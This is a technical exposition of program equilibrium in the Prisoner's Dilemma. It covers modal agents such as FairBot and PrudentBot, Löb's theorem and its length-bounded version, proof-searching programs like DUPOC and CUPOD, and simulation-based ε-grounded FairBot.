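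*Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) describes hypothetical programs that search for proofs without a length limit by consulting an oracle, a device that answers whether a statement is provable. One can also write such an agent as a formula of arithmetic with a blank for the opponent's code number. The agent cooperates if the completed statement is true and defects if it is false.

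### What makes an agent modal

Write [X(Z)] for the statement "X cooperates with Z". An agent X is modal if there are a formula φ and a fixed list of simpler modal agents Y₁, …, Yₙ such that, for every agent Z,

PA ⊢ [X(Z)] ↔ φ([Z(X)], [Z(Y₁)], …, [Z(Yₙ)]).

The formula φ may contain "and", "or", "not", "if … then" and □, and every mention of an action must appear inside a □. An agent of rank 0 refers only to how the opponent acts toward that agent. An agent of rank k may also refer to agents of lower rank, so two agents can never refer to each other.

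| Agent | Cooperates with Z if and only if | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | always | 0 |
| DefectBot | never | 0 |
| FairBot | □[Z(FairBot)] | 0 |
| PrudentBot | □[Z(PrudentBot)] and □(¬□⊥ → ¬[Z(DefectBot)]) | 1 |

The symbol ⊥ stands for a contradiction, so ¬□⊥ means that PA is consistent. PA+1 is PA with this statement added as an axiom, so proving P in PA+1 is equivalent to proving "if PA is consistent, then P" in PA. PrudentBot's second condition therefore requires a proof in PA+1 that the opponent defects against DefectBot. PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on.

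### Why two FairBots cooperate

Vladimir Slepnev first proved that FairBot cooperates with its own copy. Barasz and colleagues also give a version for two FairBots with different source code. Let A be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. Each cooperates if it finds a proof that the other does, so PA can establish from their code that

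□A → B and □B → A.

Now suppose PA proves "A and B". Then it proves A and it proves B, and by the two implications B and A are both true. PA can carry out this short argument itself:

PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).

This is the premise of Löb's theorem, which yields PA ⊢ A ∧ B, so both searches succeed and both FairBots cooperate. The proof never uses the text of either program.

No parallel argument leads to mutual defection. A FairBot defects when there is *no* proof that its opponent cooperates, and PA cannot prove that a statement has no proof. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection otherwise look equally consistent, but the FairBots cooperate because their rule depends on finding a proof of cooperation.

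The two FairBots can use different proof systems, as long as both systems include a common core strong enough for the argument. In Barasz and colleagues' example, a FairBot that uses PA+1 cooperates with one whose system contains the axiom that PA is *in*consistent, although their axioms contradict each other. The second FairBot can be exploited, though. An agent that cooperates if and only if PA is inconsistent will in fact defect, but the false axiom lets this FairBot "prove" that the agent will cooperate.

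*Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* gives a later, shorter proof of cooperation that doesn't use Löb's theorem. It assumes that each agent cooperates if it can prove the statement "if it is provable that everyone cooperates, then everyone cooperates". The proof takes about six lines of logic, compared with about eighteen for one that first proves Löb's theorem. In a two-player game, the agents' condition for cooperating is equivalent to FairBot's, so the shorter proof also applies to FairBot.

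### The case for PrudentBot

Unlike PrudentBot, FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot. Barasz and colleagues think that calling this a virtue treats CooperateBot too much like a person. In their example, someone with a cold must decide whether to go out and infect others. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital, but it almost certainly won't, whatever the host does. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus acts as CooperateBot, and nobody would infect their friends to repay the virus for not mutating. Someone who does care about the other player's welfare has different payoffs and so isn't in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

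PrudentBot's second condition is meant to identify opponents that cooperate even with DefectBot. Such an opponent isn't responding to the program it faces, so PrudentBot defects against it. Both conditions depend on proofs, and to work out whether those proofs exist, we need a method for handling the circular dependence between the two agents.

### Working out a match level by level

In each match, every agent has an action at each of the levels 0, 1, 2 and so on. The statement □P is true at level n if P is true at all levels below n. There are no levels below 0, so every □ statement is true at level 0. PA proves a statement about modal agents' actions exactly when it holds at every level, and PA+n proves it exactly when it holds at every level from n upward. The action an agent really takes is the one it has at every level from some point upward.

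Level 0 corresponds to the possibility that PA is inconsistent and proves everything. PA is consistent but can't prove that it is, so what happens at level 0 limits what PA can prove. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, a tutorial on the method, compares the levels to layers of imagination: reality, a player imagining the opponent, and the player imagining the opponent imagining the player.

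When FairBot plays against its copy, both cooperate at level 0 because every □ statement is true there. At every later level, each cooperates because the other cooperated at all earlier levels.

Against DefectBot, FairBot again cooperates at level 0. It defects at every level from 1 on, because DefectBot defected at level 0. So FairBot actually defects against DefectBot. PA can't prove this, because FairBot cooperates at level 0, but PA+1 can.

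PrudentBot's second condition holds at level n if the opponent defects against DefectBot at every level from 1 to n − 1. FairBot meets this condition at every level. PrudentBot and FairBot therefore both cooperate at level 0, and each cooperates at every higher level because the other cooperated at all the levels below it. PrudentBot also defects against DefectBot from level 1 onward, so it cooperates with a copy of itself in the same way.

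CooperateBot fails the test. At levels 0 and 1 the second condition holds trivially, and PrudentBot cooperates. At level 2 the condition also covers level 1, where CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects at level 2 and above.

| Action of the first agent named | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
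| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot against PrudentBot | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against PrudentBot | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | C | D | D |

### Why the second condition needs a stronger system

If PrudentBot used PA for both conditions, it would need a proof in PA that its opponent defects against DefectBot, which means defection at every level, including level 0. But PrudentBot itself cooperates with DefectBot at level 0, so two copies of the weakened version would defect against each other.

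The weakened version defects against every modal agent. All □ statements are true at level 0, so a modal agent takes the same action against everyone at that level. PA therefore can't prove both that the agent cooperates with PrudentBot and that it defects against DefectBot. A reader commenting on the announcement of the paper by Barasz and colleagues stated the general rule that if PA proves that a modal agent cooperates with someone, PA can't prove that it defects against anyone.

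PA+1 is the weakest of these systems that works, but it is not the best choice. Consider a rank-0 agent that cooperates if it is provable that its opponent's cooperation is provable (□□ in place of FairBot's single □). It is unexploitable and cooperates with FairBot and with itself. Against DefectBot it cooperates at levels 0 and 1 and defects only from level 2, so PA+1 can't prove that it defects. PrudentBot therefore defects against it, and both earn 1. A reply to *Is there only one FairBot?* uses this agent to answer no. Among rank-0 agents whose formulas don't nest one □ inside another, FairBot is the only unexploitable agent that cooperates with itself, up to rewording. With nesting, there are others, and PrudentBot doesn't treat them all alike.

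The same mismatch can keep PrudentBots of different strength from cooperating. One that uses PA and PA+1 defects against one that uses PA+1 and PA+2, because the latter defects against DefectBot only from level 2, which PA+1 cannot prove. In the discussion of the announcement, a coauthor of the paper suggests using PA for the first condition and something like PA+100 for the second. This version cooperates with many more partners and remains unexploitable, because it never cooperates without a proof that the opponent does.

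### Why every match has an outcome

Every mention of an action is inside a □, so an agent's action at one level depends only on lower levels. One can therefore work out the actions one level at a time, starting from the lowest, without circularity. The rule "I cooperate if and only if he does" has no □, so each player's action would depend on the other's action at the same level.

The actions also stop changing. If P fails at some level, □P is false at all higher levels, so a □ statement can change only once, from true to false. A match between two modal agents, together with their matches against the simpler agents they refer to, involves finitely many □ statements. If none of these statements changes between one level and the next, the agents' actions stay the same, and nothing changes at later levels. With m such statements, all the statements and actions have settled by level m.

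If the actions have settled by level n, PA+n proves what they are. Every modal statement of this kind is decidable once one assumes enough consistency, a general theorem that *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* credits to George Boolos's work on provability logic. Barasz and colleagues found PrudentBot only after two of them had written a program that computes outcomes this way, without searching for proofs.

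This guarantee does not extend to agents outside the class. For example, one could define an agent that cooperates if and only if PA+ω is consistent, where PA+ω combines the axioms of every PA+n. No PA+n can prove what this agent does, even though it does the same thing against every opponent.

### JustBot and the programs outside the class

Modal agents are behavioural because the formula φ takes only statements about the opponent's actions as input, and replacing these with provably equivalent statements doesn't change the result. The class therefore excludes CliqueBot and every other program that treats provably equivalent opponents differently because their source code differs.

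This exclusion can make an agent look safer than it is. JustBot cooperates with an opponent if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with *FairBot*. FairBot uses the same condition, □[Z(FairBot)], so the two take the same action against every opponent. Their programs differ because FairBot must refer to its own code, while JustBot can contain a copy of FairBot's.

No modal agent can exploit JustBot. A modal agent that defects against JustBot also defects against FairBot, because the two bots provably act alike. PA then can't prove that the agent cooperates with FairBot, so JustBot defects too.

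The admissible set could also include a program that cooperates with FairBot's exact code and defects against everything else. PA easily proves that this program cooperates with FairBot, so JustBot cooperates with it. The program defects because JustBot's code isn't FairBot's, earning 4 while JustBot gets 0.

Two JustBots cooperate, earn 3 each, and are in equilibrium among modal agents. They fail the survival test because the new program earns 4 against them. PrudentBot passes, as FairBot does, because it cooperates only after proving that the opponent cooperates with *it*. A FairBot paired with a PrudentBot also passes. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* notes that this mixed pair is also a strong equilibrium, meaning that the two players can't both gain by changing programs together.

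JustBot and FairBot get the same payoff against every modal agent, so a tournament or theorem confined to modal agents can't show which of them is safe to submit when a larger class of programs is allowed.

### What modal agents can't do

PrudentBot must refer to another agent, in this case DefectBot, to get FairBot to cooperate while defecting against CooperateBot. Barasz and colleagues prove that any rank-0 agent that gets FairBot to cooperate must also cooperate with CooperateBot. FairBot cooperates with such an agent only if PA proves that the agent cooperates with it, and that cooperation must then hold at every level. FairBot therefore also cooperates at every level, just like CooperateBot. A rank-0 agent's action depends only on how the opponent acts toward it, so it must treat the two the same way.

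Readers of the announcement looked for ways around this. Suppose an agent cooperates if it can prove that its action will match its opponent's. This agent cooperates with CooperateBot, which cooperates whatever happens, though it seems that it should defect. At level 0 both cooperate, so their actions match, and the agent goes on cooperating at every level. One reader proposed adding the condition that PA is consistent, which makes the agent defect at level 0. Its action then differs from CooperateBot's, so it defects at every later level. The modified agent and its own copy both defect at level 0, so their actions match and they cooperate from level 1 on.

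This agent is unexploitable, but it and FairBot defect against each other, as the theorem requires. Its proposer blamed FairBot, arguing that if PA were inconsistent, FairBot would cooperate with everyone and the right reply would be to defect. On this argument, FairBot refuses to cooperate because the agent would act sensibly in a situation that never arises. Mutual defection still loses the agent 2 points in every match against a FairBot. *Yet More Modal Combat* describes another agent that refers only to the match it is in. It uses one weak and one strong proof system and defects against CooperateBot, but it cooperates with only some FairBots.

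Another reader proved that no modal agent, whatever its rank, can get both FairBot and UnfairBot to cooperate. UnfairBot cooperates with an opponent if PA proves that the opponent *defects* against it. An agent would therefore have to cooperate with FairBot and defect against UnfairBot at every level, but at level 0 a modal agent does the same against both. This limit comes from the restriction to modal agents, and a program that compares text can avoid it. The program that exploits JustBot gets both to cooperate, earning 3 by cooperating with FairBot's exact code and 4 by defecting against UnfairBot.

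Each WaitFairBot has a number K and defects at levels 0 to K, whatever the opponent does. From level K + 1 on, it cooperates if the opponent has cooperated at every earlier level starting from K. Barasz and colleagues state, without printing the full proof, that a modal agent that defects against DefectBot can't reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot if K is large enough.

The level method shows why. Suppose an agent settles on defecting against DefectBot by level n, and K is at least n. WaitFairBot acts exactly like DefectBot up to level K, so the agent also defects against it at level K. WaitFairBot therefore defects at level K + 1 and every later level. To do better, the agent would have to disregard the early levels. A FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+(K+1) disregards them and cooperates with that WaitFairBot, but it fails against WaitFairBots with a larger K.

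### Would such opponents arise?

No program is best against every opponent, even when the opponents are all modal agents. TrollBot cooperates with an opponent if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with DefectBot. Arbital's *Modal combat* points out that no agent can defect against DefectBot and get TrollBot to cooperate. Every unexploitable agent therefore earns at most 1 against TrollBot, while CooperateBot earns 3.

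Barasz and colleagues don't expect some agents, including TrollBot and JustBot, to arise naturally. A reader suggested a good argument for this in TrollBot's case, based on populations. TrollBot earns 3 against CooperateBot and 1 against DefectBot, FairBot, PrudentBot and another TrollBot. FairBot earns at least as much against each of these five, and 2 points more against FairBot and PrudentBot. In a population of these programs, TrollBots therefore decline relative to FairBots under replicator dynamics. Another reader objected that people punish some strategies for cultural reasons that look arbitrary from outside, so how often one meets a TrollBot is an empirical question that no theorem will settle.

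The claim is much weaker for JustBot. Selection among modal agents can't remove JustBot, because it earns exactly what FairBot earns. JustBot is also easy to write by accident. Suppose someone publishes a FairBot that refers to itself by file name, and a second programmer edits a copy and saves it under a new name without changing the reference. The copy now checks whether its opponent cooperates with the original, which makes it a JustBot. A simple program can exploit it, such as one that cooperates only with programs on a list of approved texts, if FairBot is on the list and the edited copy isn't.

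PrudentBot's advantage over FairBot also fails against some plausible opponents. Arbital's claim that PrudentBot dominates FairBot is true against the five programs just mentioned, but against the agent with two nested □s, FairBot earns 3 and PrudentBot earns 1.

A reader found a more troubling series of opponents outside the class. The first member is CooperateBot. Each later member works out what its opponent does against the previous member and does the same. These later members are not modal, because they copy an action instead of checking whether something is provable, but they are hardly perverse. FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, so the next member cooperates with FairBot, and this continues up the series, with FairBot earning 3 against every member. PrudentBot earns 4 by defecting against CooperateBot, but the next member copies that defection, and PrudentBot earns only 1 against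 every later member.

PrudentBot therefore scores 1 point more than FairBot against each CooperateBot and 2 points fewer against each higher member of the series, so it does better overall only if CooperateBots are more than twice as common as all the higher members together. One of the authors replied that CooperateBots occur in nature and that PrudentBot should defect against the whole series unless the higher members are more common. The preference for PrudentBot thus depends on an estimate of which opponents it will meet.

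A later paper, *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*, considers problems where the rest of the world responds only to what an agent does and not to what is provable about it. It reports that, for any such problem, a suitable modal agent achieves the best possible outcome if its proof system includes a strong enough consistency axiom. The agent follows updateless decision theory (UDT), an account of rational choice. FairBot and UnfairBot both respond to what is provable about their opponent, so the result doesn't extend to games against them. Barasz and colleagues had left open whether modal agents have a natural and useful standard of optimality. An unsigned comment at the end of Arbital's article says that the evidence now points against one.

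## Proof search with a length limit

No one can run FairBot without a limit on proof length. A program following its rule would check one string after another until it found a proof that the opponent cooperates. Against DefectBot there is no such proof, so the program would search forever and never defect. The bounded FairBot checks only proofs of at most k symbols. It cooperates if one of them shows that the opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. There are finitely many strings of at most k symbols, so the search always ends. Critch and colleagues call this program DUPOC(k), short for "defect unless proof of cooperation".

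With a length limit of k, a failed search no longer means that no proof exists, because the shortest proof may be longer than k. DUPOC still can't be exploited at any k, because it cooperates only after proving that its opponent does. But if k is too small, DUPOC defects even against CooperateBot, so results about cooperation hold only when k is above some threshold.

### Löb's theorem for short proofs

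Löb's theorem explains why two unlimited FairBots cooperate, but it puts no limit on the length of the proof it guarantees, and DUPOC needs a proof that fits within its budget. *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion* (Critch, 2019) proves a version of the theorem that accounts for proof length. An earlier draft is titled *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016).

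Write □ₙP for "P has a proof of at most n symbols". Let p[k] be a statement about the number k, and let f be an increasing computable function that grows faster than log k. Suppose that, for some k₁, the proof system proves

for all k > k₁: □ₙ p[k] → p[k], where n = f(k).

Then there is a number k₂ such that the system also proves

for all k > k₂: p[k].

In the form that Critch and colleagues use, the proof system must be able to express every computable function and write the number k in about log k symbols. It must also allow abbreviations inside proofs and be able to verify any proof of length n with another proof at most a constant number of times longer.

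To apply the theorem to DUPOC, let p[k] be "DUPOC(k) cooperates with its own copy" and let f(k) = k. If p[k] has a proof of at most k symbols, DUPOC(k) finds one and cooperates, so p[k] is true. The proof system can prove this implication for all k at once, which satisfies the theorem's premise. The theorem then yields a single proof that DUPOC(k) cooperates with its copy for every k above k₂. Applying that proof to a particular k adds only about log k symbols, so for large k the whole proof fits within the limit of k symbols.

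At several talks, Critch and colleagues asked a total of about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what DUPOC does against itself. After about five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95% wrongly predicted that the search would reach its limit without finding a proof and DUPOC would defect. Their most common reason was that DUPOC would have to prove that it proves that it proves, and so on, an infinite regress that no finite proof could contain.

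A sentence that refers to itself avoids the regress. Choose a length n much smaller than f(k) but much larger than log k, and let Ψ be the sentence "if Ψ has a proof of at most n symbols, then p[k]". Suppose Ψ has such a proof. Verifying it takes a few times n symbols, and adding this verification to the proof of Ψ gives a proof of p[k] that is still shorter than f(k). By the theorem's premise, p[k] is then true. So p[k] follows if Ψ has a proof of at most n symbols, which is what Ψ states. This argument is the same for every k, so stating it for one particular k takes only about log k symbols. Ψ therefore has a proof of at most n symbols, and p[k] follows. If f grew no faster than log k, no suitable n would exist.

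### Cooperate unless the opponent provably defects

CUPOD(k), short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", swaps DUPOC's two actions. It defects if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that the opponent defects against it, and otherwise cooperates. For large k, two copies of CUPOD(k) defect against each other, even though CUPOD never defects against an opponent that cooperates and so looks kinder than DUPOC. The bounded theorem applies here too, with "CUPOD(k) defects against its own copy" as p[k], so both copies find the proof.

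If k is too small for any useful proof, two CUPODs cooperate and two DUPOCs defect. More computing power therefore turns mutual cooperation into mutual defection for CUPOD and does the reverse for DUPOC. Critch and colleagues suggest that institutions about to reveal their inner workings should first move from CUPOD-like policies to DUPOC-like ones.

The results don't require deterministic programs. Critch and colleagues describe a version of DUPOC that tries to prove that the opponent cooperates with probability at least q and, if it succeeds, cooperates with probability q itself. For large k, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1. With q = 0.9, that probability is at least 0.8, or 0.81 if the two programs' random choices are known to be independent.

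### Which opponents DUPOC cooperates with

Critch also identifies a wider class of programs that cooperate with one another. A program with budget k is "G-fair" if it provably cooperates whenever there is a short enough proof that its opponent cooperates with it. The limit on proof length depends on k and on a function G of the length of the opponent's code, so the program allows longer proofs about longer opponents. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* shows that, for a suitable G, any two G-fair programs cooperate if both budgets are large enough, even if the programs and their budgets differ.

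CooperateBot is fair because it always cooperates. CliqueBot isn't, since it defects against any program whose text differs from its own, even if that program provably cooperates. PrudentBot isn't fair either, because it defects against CooperateBot.

Fairness is sufficient but not necessary for cooperation with DUPOC. Duclaux and colleagues describe TitForTatBot, which runs its opponent against CooperateBot and copies the resulting action. TitForTatBot isn't fair, because it would defect against a program that cooperates with it but defects against CooperateBot. DUPOC still cooperates with TitForTatBot for large k, because DUPOC can prove that its own action against CooperateBot, which TitForTatBot copies, is to cooperate.

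DUPOC defects against an opponent that always cooperates if the opponent's code is so tangled that every proof that it cooperates is longer than k. This gives players a reason to submit programs that are easy to analyse.

CIMCIC(k), short for "cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation", cooperates if it can prove within k symbols that its own cooperation implies the opponent's. For large k, two CIMCICs cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's, and CIMCIC also cooperates with DUPOC. Any proof that both programs cooperate can be turned into a proof of the implication by adding a few lines, so Critch and colleagues use f(k) = k/2 in the bounded theorem, which leaves half of the k symbols for those lines. CIMCIC is unexploitable because it cooperates only if the implication is true, in which case the opponent cooperates too.

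Without a length limit, CIMCIC's rule would be equivalent to FairBot's. A proof that the opponent cooperates becomes a proof of the conditional with one more step. Conversely, if CIMCIC has a proof of the conditional, PA can prove that CIMCIC will find it and cooperate, and therefore that the opponent cooperates. With a length limit, these extra steps may make the proof of the opponent's cooperation too long even when the proof of the conditional fits.

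### The cost of searching

The search in Critch and colleagues' code tries every string made from Python's 100 printable characters, starting with the shortest. There are about 10²⁰ strings of ten characters or fewer, and even a proof that DefectBot defects is longer than that. Under Fortnow's rule, which reduces payoffs as computation time increases, a program that searched this way would keep almost none of its payoff. Barasz and colleagues also list "intractably long computations" among the reasons not to expect such cooperation in practice yet.

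Critch and colleagues reply that the bounded theorem doesn't depend on the order in which a program tries the strings. If both DUPOCs start with the proof that they cooperate, they finish in a fraction of a second. Critch and colleagues conjecture that an ordinary computer could run two DUPOCs that use the search methods of existing proof software, and leave the experiment as an open problem.

A better search order helps only if a proof exists. Against DefectBot, DUPOC must go through its entire budget before it defects. A program could avoid this by also looking for a proof that the opponent defects and stopping when it finds one, but this doesn't help if it can prove neither cooperation nor defection.

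How large k must be is also unknown. Critch and colleagues ask for a method for calculating the required proof lengths. Duclaux and colleagues' later theorems about successful searches also show that a threshold exists without giving its value.

### A concrete proof system checked by computer

Critch and colleagues list what a proof system must be able to do but don't choose a specific one. Duclaux and colleagues use a system they call S, which is PA with two added symbols, one for each action, and an axiom that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without saying which is which. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it.

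They also formalised S and the programs in Lean, a language in which software checks every step of a proof. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines over about two months. Because Lean checks the proofs, a reader doesn't have to trust the agents, only an existing library of mathematical logic and ten definitions that fix what the theorems mean.

About 96,000 of the lines establish how much work S needs to verify its own proofs. Critch and colleagues had assumed that this work grows in proportion to the length of the proof. Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16. This is enough because the argument for Löb's theorem requires S to verify only proofs whose length is a power of log k, and the sixteenth power of such a length is far below k for large enough k. The proof that two DUPOCs cooperate therefore no longer depends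 on an assumption about the proof system.

### DUPOC against CUPOD

Critch and colleagues conjectured that DUPOC defects against CUPOD and CUPOD cooperates. The programs look like mirror images, which suggests they take opposite actions, and DUPOC can't be the one that cooperates because it is unexploitable. They couldn't prove the conjecture because swapping C and D in a program's code doesn't swap them inside the proof checker. A statement about cooperation might have a proof of 1,000 symbols while its mirror image needs 1,001, so a limit of 1,000 would allow only the first proof.

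Duclaux and colleagues built S to rule this out. Exchanging the two action symbols throughout a proof in S leaves the axioms of PA unchanged, because they don't contain these symbols. The extra axiom becomes its mirror image, which is also an axiom of S. The result is therefore a valid proof of the mirrored statement, and it has the same length because every symbol counts equally. The way S refers to programs also has to respect the exchange, so Duclaux and colleagues construct program names that do.

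A program and its mirror image therefore always take opposite actions against each other. CUPOD(k) is the mirror image of DUPOC(k), so one of them cooperates and the other defects. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so DUPOC(k) defects and CUPOD(k) cooperates. This holds for every k, however small.

In this match, DUPOC earns 4 and CUPOD earns 0. Two CUPODs earn 1 each for large k, so if DUPOC is admissible, either player can do better by switching to it, and the pair is not an equilibrium.

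The proof relies on a system that treats the two action names alike. If an axiom fixed C as 0 and D as 1, swapping the names would make that axiom false, and the argument would fail. The conjecture is therefore a theorem for S, but not for every system that meets Critch and colleagues' conditions.

### A correction: DIMCID always defects

DIMCID(k), short for "defect if my cooperation implies defection", is meant to prevent exploitation. It defects if it can prove within k symbols that its own cooperation implies the opponent's defection, and otherwise cooperates. Critch and colleagues state that it cooperates with CooperateBot and class this as an easy example. CooperateBot never defects, so that implication seems impossible to prove.

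Duclaux and colleagues show that DIMCID in fact defects against every opponent once k is large enough. A conditional is true whenever its first half is false, so "if DIMCID cooperates, the opponent defects" is true if DIMCID defects. A short proof that DIMCID defects would therefore give it a proof of the conditional, and it would defect. This makes "DIMCID defects" a self-fulfilling statement of the kind the bounded theorem covers. The argument does not depend on the opponent's behaviour.

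CIMCIC avoids this problem because its conditional begins with "if I cooperate". Proving that CIMCIC cooperates doesn't make that conditional true, since the opponent must still cooperate. The correction also settles how DUPOC plays against DIMCID, another question Critch and colleagues had left open. DIMCID defects for large k, so DUPOC finds no proof that DIMCID cooperates, and both defect.

### Proving that a search fails

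The results so far depend on searches that succeed or on searches that fail because the statement is false. Some programs cooperate only because one of their own searches fails, and their opponents may need to prove that it fails. For a given k, there are finitely many strings to check, so S can always prove that a failed search fails. But this proof, which we call a certificate, may be longer than k.

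Some certificates must be too long. Duclaux and colleagues demonstrate this with AntiBot, which searches for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects against its own copy. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If such a proof existed, AntiBot would find it and cooperate, so S would have proved something false. No such proof exists, so the search fails and AntiBot defects. The statement "AntiBot defects" is therefore true, but every proof of it is longer than k symbols.

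In other cases, whether the certificate fits depends on how hard it is for S to prove its own consistency up to a given length. A contradiction implies every statement, so if S could prove a contradiction in slightly fewer than k symbols, it could prove any reasonably short statement in at most k symbols. A certificate that one such statement has no proof within k symbols can therefore be extended, with a few more lines, into a proof that S proves no contradiction within about that length.

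*Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák, 2016) reviews what logicians know about such consistency proofs. In 1979, Harvey Friedman showed that proving there is no contradiction of length n takes at least nᵋ symbols for some ε above zero. Later work raised this lower bound to about n/log² n for one kind of proof system. Proofs of polynomial length exist, but none of these results shows whether about n symbols are enough. Duclaux and colleagues call this question the bounded consistency problem and know of no solution.

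In a blog post, *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch writes that he could probably have used Pudlák's earlier work to show quickly that bounded programs cooperate if the programs hadn't referred to the lengths of proofs about themselves. Most of his work went into getting around this self-reference.

The problem affects cooperation with DBot, one of the programs that Duclaux and colleagues study. DBot does the opposite of what its opponent does against DefectBot. DUPOC defects against DefectBot, so DBot cooperates with DUPOC. To cooperate in return, DUPOC(k) needs a certificate of at most k symbols showing that its own search against DefectBot fails. Both programs earn 3 if the certificate fits within that limit; otherwise DUPOC defects and earns 4, while DBot earns 0.

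With no limit on proof length, FairBot defects against DBot, because cooperating would require PA to prove its own consistency. A length limit might therefore allow cooperation that the unlimited version can't achieve.

The result of even a simple check can be hard to prove if the check is done by proof search. CupodTrollBot cooperates with every program except CUPOD(k), which it recognises by searching for a proof that the opponent's code is CUPOD's. It cooperates with DUPOC because this search fails, so DUPOC again needs a certificate of that failure. If CupodTrollBot instead compared the opponent's code with CUPOD's directly, DUPOC could prove for large k that the two differ and that CupodTrollBot therefore cooperates.

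The outcome of CUPOD against CIMCIC, which Critch and colleagues also left open, depends on whether each program's proof search succeeds. If CIMCIC can prove its conditional within k symbols, both cooperate. If it can't, but CUPOD can prove that CIMCIC defects, both defect. If both searches fail, CUPOD cooperates and CIMCIC defects.

### PrudentBot with a budget

When proof length is unlimited, PrudentBot relies on PA+1 to prove that a search in PA fails. Critch and colleagues asked whether a bounded version exists. Duclaux and colleagues define one that cooperates only if it can prove in S, using at most k symbols per proof, that the opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

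PrudentBot(k) exists and always halts, but it might not cooperate with any opponent. DUPOC(k) defects against DefectBot because its proof search fails. To cooperate with DUPOC(k), PrudentBot(k) therefore needs a proof of at most k symbols that this search fails. It needs the same kind of proof to cooperate with CIMCIC or a copy of itself.

Duclaux and colleagues work out how PrudentBot(k) plays against 14 programs, including itself, for large k. If the certificates don't fit, it defects against all 14. If they do fit, it cooperates with DUPOC, CIMCIC, its own copy and a simulating program called EBot, and all four cooperate in return. With a single shared budget, nobody knows whether PrudentBot ever cooperates.

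Barasz and colleagues were confident in 2014 that their results would carry over to programs that search for proofs of limited length. They noted that logicians already had bounded versions of Löb's theorem and wrote that "with the right parameters all of our theorems will hold for such agents". But in 2022, Critch and colleagues said it was unclear whether existing results were enough to construct bounded versions of all the modal agents.

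### Would unequal budgets help?

The "right parameters" could include different budgets for PrudentBot's two searches. Duclaux and colleagues use the same k for every search in a match, so their results don't rule this out. Critch's theorem about fair programs allows the two players to have different budgets, but PrudentBot isn't fair, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

The polynomial upper bound that Pudlák describes suggests that a higher length limit for the DefectBot condition could work. Suppose PrudentBot searches up to k symbols for a proof that the opponent cooperates with it, and up to K symbols for a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot. If K is a suitable polynomial in k, the proof that DUPOC(k) defects against DefectBot fits within K symbols. The same K would be enough against a copy of PrudentBot, because the copy defects against DefectBot as soon as its k-symbol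 search fails.

That satisfies only one of the two conditions. The opponent must also be able to prove within its own budget that PrudentBot's longer search succeeds, because otherwise it cannot establish that PrudentBot cooperates. None of these papers gives this argument, so the 2014 statement remains unproved for PrudentBot.

Even if the argument works, no fixed K is enough for every opponent. By Friedman's lower bound, the certificate for DUPOC(m) takes at least about mᵋ symbols. Once m is large enough for that length to exceed K, PrudentBot defects against DUPOC(m), and both earn 1. Two DUPOCs, by contrast, cooperate whenever both their budgets are large enough, however far apart those budgets are.

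### Which results carry over

| Result with unlimited proofs | With one shared budget k |
|---|---|
| FairBot is unexploitable and defects against DefectBot | True for every k |
| FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and with its own copy | True for large k |
| PrudentBot is unexploitable and defects against CooperateBot | True for every k |
| PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with its own copy | True only if the certificates fit |
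| A short calculation finds the outcome of any match between modal agents | No bounded version known |

A length limit guarantees that every match between proof-searching programs ends, but there is no general method for predicting the outcome. The level-by-level method for modal agents does not account for proof length, and Critch and colleagues list finding a version that does as an open problem.

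Duclaux and colleagues instead settle matches one at a time. The largest of their four program collections has 12 programs and therefore 78 pairs, counting each program's match with its own copy. PrudentBot and DIMCID are not among the 12. For large k, Duclaux and colleagues determine the outcomes of 69 pairs. The outcomes of the other nine depend on whether certificates fit within the length limit, and all nine include DUPOC or CIMCIC.

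## Programs that simulate their opponent

Two programs that each start by running the other never finish. Oesterheld's ε-grounded FairBot avoids this by cooperating immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program against its own and copies the opponent's action.

Suppose two copies meet and ε is 0.1. The first copy draws a random number and, with probability 0.9, simulates the second. The simulated copy makes its own draw and, with probability 0.9, simulates the first. The chance that this chain is still going after n draws is 0.9ⁿ, which is about 0.5% after 50 draws and approaches zero as n grows, so the chain ends with probability one. The last run cooperates, the run that started it copies that action, and so on back to the real move, so both copies always cooperate.

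The average number of runs in a chain, counting the real one, is 1/ε, or ten here. Only one of the two programs has to be grounded. Oesterheld allows the other's ε to be zero, which makes the chain about twice as long.

### Why cooperation is the best reply

Suppose an opponent cooperates with probability p against ε-grounded FairBot, both in simulations and in its real move. Then ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p. Using this as q in the average payoff 1 + 3q − p, the opponent earns

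1 + 3(ε + (1 − ε)p) − p = 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)p.

If ε is below 2/3, the opponent's expected payoff rises with p, so its best reply is to cooperate every time and earn 3. If ε is exactly 2/3, the opponent earns 3 whatever p is. With ε = 0.1, the expected payoff is 1.3 + 1.7p, so an opponent earns 1.3 by always defecting, 2.15 by cooperating half the time and 3 by always cooperating.

A smaller ε gives a defector less but makes the chain longer.

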